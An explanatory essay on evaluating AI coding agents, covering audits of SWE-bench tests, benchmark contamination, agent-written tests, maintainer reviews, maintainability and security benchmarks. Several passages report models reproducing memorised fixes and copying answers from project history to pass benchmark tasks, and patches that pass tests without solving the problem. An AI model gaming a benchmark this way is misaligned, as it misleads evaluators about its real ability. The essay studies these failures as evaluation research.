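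Ma and colleagues looked for incorrect patches that pass the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all 500 problems and passed the hidden tests on 425 (85.0%). A language-model auditor then tried to write a new test for each passing patch. The test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference patch passed it.

The auditor found such a test for 134 of the 425 passing patches, which left 291 of the 500 problems solved (58.2%). Ma and colleagues describe the drop as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8% of all 500 problems and 31.5% of the passing patches.

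According to one sentence in an appendix, nobody had run this audit, which contradicts results elsewhere in the paper. But the same kind of audit on another set of Opus 4.8's patches overturned 122 of 421 verdicts (29.0%), so the finding doesn't depend on one run.

The drop was much larger on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with bigger changes. There, the auditor overturned about 72% of the passing patches, which lowered the share of solved problems from 61.2% to 17.4%.

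### When a difference is an error

An agent's patch can behave differently from the developers' patch without being wrong. If the developers' patch rounds half a cent up and the agent's rounds it down, a test can detect the difference, but the software's owner may never have said which is right.

The review *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, PatchDiff, of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' available tests, not only those the benchmark uses, showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Newly generated tests found suspicious differences from the reference patch in 260.

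People then examined 77 of the suspicious patches. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Counting every difference as an error would therefore have had clear support in fewer than a third of these cases.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, tried to separate real errors from harmless differences automatically. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An agent splits the request into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
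2. It reads the patch for likely mistakes, including code that the official tests never run.
3. It writes a test for each suspected mistake. The patch must fail the test and the reference must pass it.
4. A second agent checks whether the request really requires the tested behaviour, without using the reference to decide.

One patch had to compress data to below a size limit. It cut off the compressed data at one byte under the limit, which left a file that nobody could decompress. The official tests passed it because they only compared sizes. Other patches failed when a file name contained a colon. The request hadn't made clear how to handle colons, so Yao and colleagues blamed the request rather than the patches.

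Requiring support from the request gives much lower figures than Ma and colleagues found:

| Benchmark | Passing patches overturned by Ma and colleagues | Passing patches overturned by Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.5% | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 72% | 29.2% |

The rule about requirements probably explains part of the gap. Ma and colleagues also meant to discard tests of anything the task didn't require, but their auditor worked from a specification written by an agent that could see the reference patch, so it could have included details that mattered only to that patch. The gap may also be partly due to Yao and colleagues auditing patches by GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Opus 4.8 on these two benchmarks, and one auditor may have searched more thoroughly than the other.

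Of the 1,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, 805 passed, and Yao and colleagues found 61 of those (7.6%) to be wrong. The 7.6% seems closer to the share of passing patches that fail to do what someone asked for. It is not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. If all 195 failing attempts were also wrong, 61 of 256 wrong patches passed, or 24%. If some of the failing attempts were correct, the rate would be higher.

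### Formal and plain-language specifications

Ma and colleagues also asked whether agents make fewer mistakes when they get a formal specification. This is a precise statement of what the code must do, written in a mathematical language so that a tool can check whether the code meets it for every possible input. For the shop, the specification might be that for every total of at least €100 and every voucher, the amount due is 90% of the total minus the voucher, or zero if that is negative.

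The team had agents write formal specifications for all 500 problems, using the reference patches as a guide. Opus 4.8 then attempted the problems with either a formal specification or one in structured plain English.

| What the agent received | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a further check |
|---|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Plain-language specification | 97.8% | 80.0% |
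| Formal specification, average of three tools | 95.1% | 94.2% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct, but the last column combines two different checks. For the first two rows, the auditor searched for differences from the reference. For the formal specifications, a tool proved that a version of the fix written in the tool's own language met the specification, and three language-model judges decided whether that version matched the Python patch. The team did not run the auditor on these patches.

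The formal check can be lenient. When agents wrote their own formal specifications, the check lowered the average score by only 0.1 points. Yet a separate audit found faults in about half of the specifications behind patches that passed the tests, usually because they left out part of what the issue required. A proof can't reveal a mistake in behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. The specifications in the table had passed much stricter checks, so the 94.2% is more credible, but it still isn't directly comparable with the 80.0%.

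The experiment gives better evidence that a correct specification of either kind helps with small fixes. But on SWE-bench Pro, agents with a formal specification passed the tests on 55.8% to 59.9% of problems, compared with 61.2% for agents without one. On SWE-bench Verified, agents that wrote their own specifications gained almost nothing, scoring between 83.8% and 85.6%. The useful specifications were produced with access to the answer, which a shop owner ordering new software does not have.

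### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

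OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. One issue asked pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to take account of type hints (notes about what kind of value a variable holds). The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. A patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed immediately.
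- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description hadn't requested. One developer's patch had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share of the benchmark may be higher, since the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. It also isn't a false rejection rate, because a flawed test may reject some correct patches and accept others.

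All 82 had passed the expert review in 2024. Perhaps it's hard to recognise that a test is too narrow before seeing a correct solution fail it.

### Memorised answers

A model can pass an unfair test more easily if it has seen the answer in training. Researchers call this contamination, and SWE-bench is exposed to it because its problems and fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the setting appeared in a later version of the software.

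OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of fixes or problem descriptions that they should not have had access to. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact code change. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination and weak tests need different remedies. Wu and colleagues point out that a new problem can have weak tests, and that a strong suite can grade a memorised answer. Replacing old problems with new ones therefore reduces memorisation but doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

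### The replacement benchmark had similar flaws

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the review behind the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

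Some descriptions left out things that the tests required, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests demanded a particular implementation, as in the earlier audit. Others checked too little of the requested feature and so accepted faulty code. The engineers chose this last flaw as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, whereas the agent review did so in 4.1%.

If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have passed much more than 70%. The 80.3% score means that models passed many broken tasks anyway, some because the tests were lenient and perhaps others because the model guessed or remembered a missing detail.

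Some models also copied the answers from fixes in the projects' recorded history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied fixes in more than 12% of the attempts that the startup Datacurve reviewed.

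Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a benchmark that competes with SWE-bench Pro, and wrote its tasks and tests from scratch. In May 2026 it compared the two by running ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks from each benchmark, then using a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. The SWE-bench Pro figures are probably shares of all attempts, not of wrong and correct patches separately, because they add up to about the 32% that VentureBeat gives as the overall error rate.

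Yao and colleagues overturned 1,240 of DeepSWE's 2,848 passing patches (43.5%). That is about 20% of all the attempts they considered, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. Both groups relied on language models to decide what counted as correct. Yao and colleagues' evidence is easier to check, because each overturned patch comes with a test that anyone can rerun. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in a low figure. But some of the overturned patches could reflect disputes about what a request implied, so the true share of wrong patches is uncertain.

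### How well agents' own tests judge patches

Outside benchmarks, there is often no official test suite, and agents write the tests. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. The researchers collected 82,579 patches that AI agents had written for 619 tasks from three benchmarks. An agent wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on the original code, the reference patch and every collected patch.

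A patch counts as correct here if it passed the benchmark's official tests. For each task, Lu and colleagues calculated what share of the wrong patches the agent's tests rejected and what share of the correct patches the tests accepted, then averaged each share over the 619 tasks.

| Author of the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% |
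| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at catching wrong patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. On 9.21% of tasks, the highest share for any agent, its suites rejected the original code, accepted the reference and judged every collected patch correctly. This is a demanding standard, because one wrong verdict among an average of 133 patches is enough to miss it.

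The tasks were also harder than usual, because Lu and colleagues removed those for which agents consistently wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

The chance that a passing patch is correct depends on these two rates and on what share of all the patches tested were correct.

Suppose we run GPT-5.6 Sol's tests on 1,000 patches, half of them correct. About 251 of the 500 correct patches pass, and so do about 57 of the wrong ones. The other 249 correct patches and 443 wrong patches fail. So 251 of the 308 passing patches are correct, or 81%, and 443 of the 692 failing patches are wrong, or 64%.

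In general, if a share p of the patches is correct, and the tests accept a share a of the correct patches and a share b of the wrong ones, then

chance that a passing patch is correct = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

For these tests, a is 0.502 and b is at most 0.1143. The next table shows how much the result depends on p.

| Share of patches that are correct | Chance that a passing patch is correct | Chance that a failing patch is wrong |
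|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 94% |
| 50% | 81% | 64% |
| 90% | 98% | 17% |

As the last row shows, if 90% of a coding agent's patches are correct, about five in six of those that fail these tests are correct too. A team that automatically discarded every failing patch would therefore discard mostly correct ones. If only 10% of the agent's patches are correct, two-thirds of those that pass are wrong.

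These percentages are minimums because Lu and colleagues counted the test runs that gave no usable verdict as neither acceptances nor rejections. The calculation also applies average rates to every patch, although the tests did much better on some tasks than on others.

When half of the patches are correct, a patch that passes Opus 4.8's tests has a 75% chance of being correct, and one that fails them has a 76% chance of being wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests are therefore better for deciding which patches to release without another check, and Opus 4.8's are better for deciding which to discard.

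Errors in the official tests also affect these figures. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch that the official tests had rejected because of the order. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also required an error message if the list was empty, so they rejected a patch that the official tests had passed. The issue mentioned neither the order nor an empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly wrong to require the error message, but the mistake over the order may have been in the official tests.

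### Repairing a suite without making it unfair

The usual remedy for false acceptance is to add tests. EvalPlus did this in 2023 for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises. Wu and colleagues describe how it generated many more inputs, removed the invalid ones and used reference solutions to get the expected answers. The new tests exposed faulty programs that had passed the original ones.

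This is harder for large projects, because the reference contains arbitrary choices as well as required behaviour. SWE-ABS, which strengthens SWE-bench's tests, inspected all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found new tests in 53 of them that depended on how the reference patch happened to behave. It revised or removed those tests. The improved suite then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, though some of these may be correct if any of the remaining new tests are unfair.

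Yao and colleagues found the same danger when they tried to make TestJack cheaper. The full version examines every patch separately, while the cheaper version examines a few patches for each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, the cheaper version rejected 72.4% of the patches that the full version rejected, at 15.4% of the cost. But it rejected many more patches overall, and only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full version's. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to vague requests, since a single test of an unclear requirement can reject every patch based on a different interpretation.

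A team that adds tests should therefore also check that the suite still accepts several correct solutions, preferably ones that work in different ways. Accepting the reference patch is only weak evidence that a suite is fair, because that patch passes even when the tests require its arbitrary choices.

Sometimes the tests are fine but the software that runs them is faulty. The UTBoost study corrected how SWE-bench read its test logs, and this alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

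In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) gives a simple way to detect wrong verdicts. Models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly. These copies are correct, so any failure recorded for them is a mistake. In one archive of results for Java bugs, on the bugs where both GPT-4 and another model, RepairLLaMA, had copied the fix, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies had a recorded failure, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Such errors can make one model look worse than another even when their patches are identical.

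### When no test settles the question

Auditors often search for a counterexample and don't find one, but this doesn't show that the patch is correct. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, a tool called DiffTGen found tests that exposed faults in 39 of 79 suspicious patches. The other 40 might have been correct, or might have failed on an input the tool never tried.

Human review doesn't always settle whether a patch is correct either. In another study in the review, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report uncertain cases separately instead of labelling each one "correct" or "wrong".

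Nafis applies the same idea to comparisons between methods of choosing patches. He first assumes that each unchecked patch has whichever status most favours one method, then whichever most favours the other. If the same method wins both times, the comparison is decided. Otherwise, it needs more evidence.

More testing can't settle every open comparison, because it can only prove patches wrong. When two methods would tie if every unchecked patch were wrong, testing can never show that one is better. Nafis found such a case after 34.7 hours of computing time on tests. Rerunning the developers' fix settled it in 0.8 hours.

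## What judging the code itself adds

The four main ways to judge a program by its code are review, static analysis, metrics and proof, and they differ in what they can establish.

A reviewer who compares the code with the request can find almost any kind of fault, including a feature the agent forgot to write. But a clean review shows only that the reviewer noticed nothing wrong. In the experiment with planted issues, reviewers noticed about half of them.

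A static analysis tool can, for example, trace a voucher's value from the customer's browser to the bill and warn that nothing checks it on the way, even if no test takes that route. Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation implies that no tool can answer such questions correctly for every program, so practical tools miss some faults or raise some false alarms. The tool also has no record of what the owner promised, so it can't determine whether a valid Python comparison such as `total > 100` is the right one.

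Cyclomatic complexity, the best-known metric, counts the decisions in a function and adds one. The discount function has one `if`, so it scores 2 both before and after someone corrects the comparison. A metric like this can at most help predict where faults are.

### What a proof covers

A proof can establish that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Here is the discount function with both faults repaired:

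```python
def amount_due(total, voucher):
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.90
    return max(total - voucher, 0)
```

Suppose the specification is to take 10% off orders of €100 or more, then subtract the voucher, and never bill less than zero. The proof has two cases. If the total is at least 100, the function takes off 10%, subtracts the voucher and returns zero if the result is negative. If the total is below 100, it does the same without the discount. Every order falls into one of these cases, so the function is right for all of them. A proof checker can confirm each step mechanically, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

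But somebody has to check the specification. The table shows the results of checking three programs against four specifications. The second program differs from the repaired one only in using `> 100`, and the third charges everyone nothing.

| Specification | Repaired program | Program with `> 100` | Program that charges nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount from €100, and no negative bills | Proved | Fails at €100 | Fails |
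| Discount only above €100, and no negative bills | Fails at €100 | Proved | Fails |
| No negative bills | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| If the total is above €100 and below €50, the bill is right | Proved | Proved | Proved |

If a specification has the wrong threshold, the faulty program satisfies it and the correct one fails it. "No negative bills" is true but too weak, because a program that charges €0 for every order also satisfies it. The specification about totals both above €100 and below €50 is empty, because no order meets its condition and so every program satisfies it.

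In a real project, the contradictory conditions may be in different files, which makes them harder to notice. One check is to have the tool try to prove something absurd under the same conditions, such as that every bill is €7. If it succeeds, the conditions contradict each other. Agents need such checks because many in Luu's experiment proved facts that had little to do with their bugs. Ma and colleagues also found that agents' specifications often left out part of the request.

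A proof also doesn't cover code outside it. This one treats numbers as exact, but Python's ordinary decimals are approximate. Adding up a thousand €0.10 items one by one gives 99.9999999999986, so a customer who buys a thousand ten-cent stickers would miss the discount. The proof about `amount_due` would still hold, because the function received a total below 100. Running the whole shop with that basket would expose the fault.

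### What four maintainers would not merge

The most direct evidence of what reading code adds to testing it comes from a study that METR published in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. They didn't know which patches came from an AI. The researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, so they judged the patches mainly by reading them.

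About half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. To measure that strictness and inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were approved for 34% of issues scores 50%. On average, models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it.

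The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject a third of the human patches affected the AI patches in the same proportion. The human patches had an advantage, because their authors had already revised them in response to review. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is hard to tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

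For each rejection, the maintainers gave one main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to do what the issue asked. METR breaks these down by model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 had few more approvals than 3.7 Sonnet. Many of its patches moved from failing the tests to having only poor code quality.
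- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Code quality accounts for only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors.

The reasons for rejection matter because only some of them imply a fault in the tests. A patch rejected for ignoring the project's conventions may still work, as the tests indicated. But if a patch was rejected because it doesn't solve the problem, the tests missed a fault that the maintainer caught by reading the code. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing patches were faulty. Some of the maintainers' judgements that a patch didn't work could also be mistaken.

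The maintainers disagreed with the tests much less about patches that had failed. They looked at 31 of these patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This sample was small and not random.

The study is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected patch. METR states that it is not claiming the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

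A smaller METR study from August 2025 had similar results. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, including Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests themselves and considered none of them ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while a person would take an average of 1.3 hours to do one of the original tasks. They applied a stricter standard than the later study, which told maintainers to ignore missing tests.

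### Agents that extend their own code

Maintainers care about code quality largely because they will have to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents' earlier decisions affect their later work. An agent builds a program from a description, then receives new requirements in stages, with a fresh session each time. One program is a code search tool that starts with Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, and later has to find patterns in the structure of the code. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every function would have to rewrite most of them.

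The benchmark has 36 such problems with 196 stages in total. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5, the best of them, passed every test in 14.8% of the stages. Tests from earlier stages still apply in later ones, so one early mistake can make an agent fail every stage after it.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their "verbosity" score is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Their "erosion" score shows how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

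weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 36-line function with a complexity of 12 and three 9-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The big function weighs 12 × √36 = 72, and the small ones weigh 4 × √9 = 12 each. Erosion is therefore 72/108, or 67%.

Erosion averaged 68% for the agents' code, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

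It is less clear that erosion made the programs harder to extend. Pass rates fell in later stages, but those stages might simply have been harder. When Orlanski and colleagues added a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.4 also did slightly worse, and GPT 5.3 Codex did equally well with much cleaner code. If erosion had been the main obstacle, reducing it should have helped, at least by the later stages. Erosion might still matter over years of changes, or to people working on the code.

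### Testing maintainability by asking for changes

Someone who judges only outcomes could reply that maintainability is also behaviour, but observed later. One can test whether code is easy to change by asking for a change and checking whether it works. Two studies from 2026 did this while controlling for the difficulty of the change, and their results partly conflict.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took existing benchmark problems, deleted the contents of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite them until the old tests passed. An agent then attempted each original problem twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the human originals. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), by up to 13.1 percentage points.

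In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of their own. Building on their own patches lowered their success rate by 5.6 percentage points. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the difference grew to 14.0 points, with success falling from 33.6% to 19.6%.

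The researchers then separated the cases by whether the agent's earlier code already failed any of the earlier tests:

| Agent's earlier code | Cases | All tests passed, starting from developers' code | All tests passed, starting from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The agents never saw these tests and weren't told to repair old faults, so the 1.9% is not surprising. More interestingly, where the agent's earlier code worked, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. After excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, the agent's code was ahead by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

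Patel and colleagues also started from agent code that passed the old tests, yet they found a disadvantage in building on it. This may be because their agents' code behaved differently in ways the tests didn't cover. When the agent had changed how a function checked its input or handled errors, the odds that only the version built on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the original reported an error. Such differences explain only part of the gap, since a model judge traced 20.6% of the failures it examined to them. Patel and colleagues also used older models than Pan's study did.

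The studies suggest that the main problem for another agent is code that works wrongly or differently, more than untidy code. This supports the reply that future changes can measure maintainability. But the changes in Pan's study were small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' patches, and results from three successive changes can't show what happens after three hundred.

Choosing which changes to ask for is also difficult in practice. The shop's code might accept a new promotion easily but need weeks of work before it can sell in dollars, because forty functions assume that prices are in euros. Someone reading the code could notice this today. A test of future changes would reveal it only if somebody thought to try another currency, and that test would probably take more work than reading the code.

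The result may also depend on who makes the change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with human developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who extended them without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals.

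The median time for the second change was 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect either way. The experiment took place in late 2024, when most participants used assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. People guided these assistants as they wrote the code, so the result is weak evidence about programs that an agent wrote alone and nobody read.

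### Security flaws that pass every functional test

A functional test checks that a program does what its users need, but the same program may also do what an attacker wants. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to write a function that stores a value from the user in a web response header. The model's code stored whatever it received, which worked for every normal value. But each line of a header is a separate instruction to the browser, so an attacker who includes a line break in the value can add their own instructions. All five of the model's attempts had this flaw. Across four openly available models, 29.2% of the programs that passed the same benchmark's functional tests failed its security tests.

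*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *SusVibes*, a benchmark that scores each patch to a large project for both function and security. Each of its 186 tasks is to write a feature that human programmers first wrote with a security flaw and later repaired. The request doesn't mention the flaw. The original functional tests check whether the feature works, and tests from the repair check whether the flaw has returned.

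SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks, more than any other agent, but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure. The tasks were features where people had already made a dangerous mistake, so this rate may not hold for ordinary programs.

In one task, the agent had to write a function for Django, a web framework, that checks a password. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The secure version does extra work first so that every check takes about the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can find out which usernames exist by measuring the delays. Both versions correctly refuse the login, so both would pass a test that checks only the answer.

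Newer models do better. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, September 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of a version of the same benchmark, and both the functional and security tests on 37.4%. These figures exclude solutions that the model had memorised or otherwise copied. More than half of its working solutions still failed the security tests. Compagna writes for Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents and so benefits from low scores.

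A functional score is also a poor guide to which agent is safer. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) found a rough positive correlation between agents' functional and security results, with exceptions. But in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the coding tool Cursor scored 84.9% for function with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, while its security scores were 24.0% and 11.2% respectively.

### Why attack tests still need a reader

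Attack tests are behavioural too. All these benchmarks send the program an input, such as a line break or a forged request, and check what happens. Timing the program can expose even the Django flaw, so reading the code is not the only way to find security flaws.

But a tester has to know which attack to try. SusVibes could use tests from real repairs because people had already discovered the flaws. The owner of a new shop has no list of known flaws, and the request for the software may not suggest any. Al Mamun and Uddin compared ways of finding the relevant entry in a public catalogue of 944 software weaknesses. Searching with the text of the request put the right weakness among the top five results in 47.1% of cases. Their full method, in which a model first generated a hypothetical insecure program for the task, raised this to 89.1%.

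The existing code sometimes shows which behaviour to test. Compagna describes a task in Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices and whose error log can contain sensitive data. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves fixed files, noticed that it never checks whether the visitor has logged in, and therefore served the log in a different way. A single request from someone who isn't logged in can test for this flaw, but the reason to try that request comes from reading the code.

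Attack tests can also reject secure programs. Zhao's team checked all of their security tests by hand and rewrote those that required one particular implementation. Endor Labs still excludes some tasks from its scores because it considers their tests too strict. A security fix can also break the program. One model repaired the header function by allowing only a single language code, so the function rejected the ordinary lists of preferred languages that browsers send. This is a reason to keep both kinds of test.

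### How well metrics predict failures

Metrics would be useful even as indirect evidence if they could show people which code to check. The best evidence for this comes from CodeHealth, a score sold by CodeScene. The score starts at 10 and falls for each of about 25 kinds of problem, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier research linking low scores to more defects and higher maintenance costs, though Borg works for CodeScene.

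*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) tested whether AI models break healthy code less often than unhealthy code. The models had to refactor programs, or reorganise the code without changing what it does. A Qwen model broke 19.3% of the healthy programs and 27.8% of the unhealthy ones. For Claude Sonnet, the rates were 13.2% and 16.0%, but the difference was not significant.

These differences are too small for a team to use in deciding which changes to trust. The healthy and unhealthy groups were almost equal in size. A team that checked only the unhealthy half of the Qwen model's work would have found 59% of the broken programs, compared with about 50% if it had checked a random half. For Sonnet, checking the unhealthy half would have found only 55%.

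*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found a larger effect when agents got guidance based on the score. On code rated 9, guidance raised the rate of effective refactoring by 26 to 34 percentage points compared with a basic prompt. On code rated 5, it made almost no difference in C++ and lowered the rate by 8 points in Java and 25 in Python, because agents broke the programs more often. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and few programs had low ratings.

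Other studies found little or no predictive value. In the comparison by Patel and colleagues, differences in complexity between the human and agent versions didn't predict which one the next agent would fail on. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none predicted when the agent's own code would cause a failure. However, lower complexity was associated with some extra successes.

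The results may differ because the CodeHealth studies covered programs ranging from tidy to very tangled, while Patel's and Pan's teams compared two versions of the same small piece of code, which probably had similar scores. It therefore seems reasonable to use a metric to find the worst files in a large project, but not to choose between two patches.

### How well reviewers predict failures

Claude Opus 5's score of 71.9% on CRBugBench is strong evidence that a model can find bugs by reading code. But every pull request in that benchmark contains a bug, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would raise a serious objection to code that works. An objection, like a failed test, is weaker evidence of a bug if working code often gets one too.

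Suppose one change in 20 is faulty, and a reviewer objects to 72% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it objects to 36 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 16% of its objections are about faulty changes. Its approval is more useful, because only 14 of the 774 changes it approves (1.8%) are faulty, compared with 5% before the review. The 20% is invented, and a team would have to measure how often its own reviewer objects to sound changes.

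Models also miss faults when reading code, such as broken features in web applications and bugs that only someone who knows a particular trade would recognise. The maintainers refused 32% of patches that had already been accepted, which suggests that human reviewers are inconsistent too.

A reviewer's objections are more reliable if each one must come with a test that fails because of the alleged fault. Yao and colleagues required such tests from their agent when it read patches for likely mistakes. This requirement filters out many false alarms without a person having to judge each one, although someone still has to decide whether the request required the tested behaviour. The method doesn't work for objections about how hard the code will be to understand.
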